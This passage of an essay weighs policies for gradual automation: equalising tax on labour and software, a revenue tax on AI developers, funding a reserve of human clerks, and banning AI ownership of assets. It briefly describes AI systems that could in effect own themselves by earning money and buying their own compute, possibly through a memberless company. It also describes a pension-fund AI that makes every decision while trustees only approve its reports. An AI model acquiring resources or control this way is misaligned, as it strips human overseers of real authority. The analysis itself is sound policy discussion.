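Fairness is a reasonable argument for taxing automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers of people face payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI has few equivalents. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes on labour were at least 25 percent, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and software. If a job costs $50,000 before tax whether a person or a program does it, taxes at those rates bring the cost to $62,500 for the person and $52,500 for the program. The firm then has a reason to automate even though the program is no better, and equal tax rates would remove that reason.

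Taxes on AI developers' revenue would do little where AI is really much cheaper than a worker. In the example of the clerk, a 100 percent tax, passed on in full, would raise the price of the AI from $2,000 to $4,000, and the company would still save $56,000. The tax would have to be 2,900 percent to raise the AI's price to the clerk's $60,000, and that rate would rise as AI got cheaper. A developer could also record its revenue in a country without the tax.

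A tax on AI revenue is therefore better at raising money than at slowing automation, and its value depends largely on how the government spends the money. Suppose the same choice arises for a million clerks. Covering the full $58,000 difference for each would cost $58 billion a year. Keeping one clerk in 20 would cost $2.9 billion a year and preserve a group who could still do the work and teach it. They would need real cases to stay in practice. A government short of money would also be tempted to cut a programme whose benefits appear only when the AI fails.

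The other proposal is to restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that some could in effect own themselves, by earning money and paying for their own computers. Software can't legally own property today, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American rules on limited liability companies may let a program control a company that has no human members. A legislature could close that gap fairly easily, since banks and company registries already have to ask who controls an account. The restriction would also cost ordinary businesses almost nothing, so few would have a reason to oppose it.

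But ownership has little to do with most gradual automation. A pension fund's AI could choose every investment and vote at every shareholders' meeting, while the trustees approve its reports. The fund would comply with the ban on AIs owning assets, because the pensioners would own them all. To return some control to the trustees, the law would have to limit what the AI may decide, for instance by requiring the trustees to choose the largest investments themselves. The fund would then have to pay for people who understand those investments well enough to disagree with the AI.
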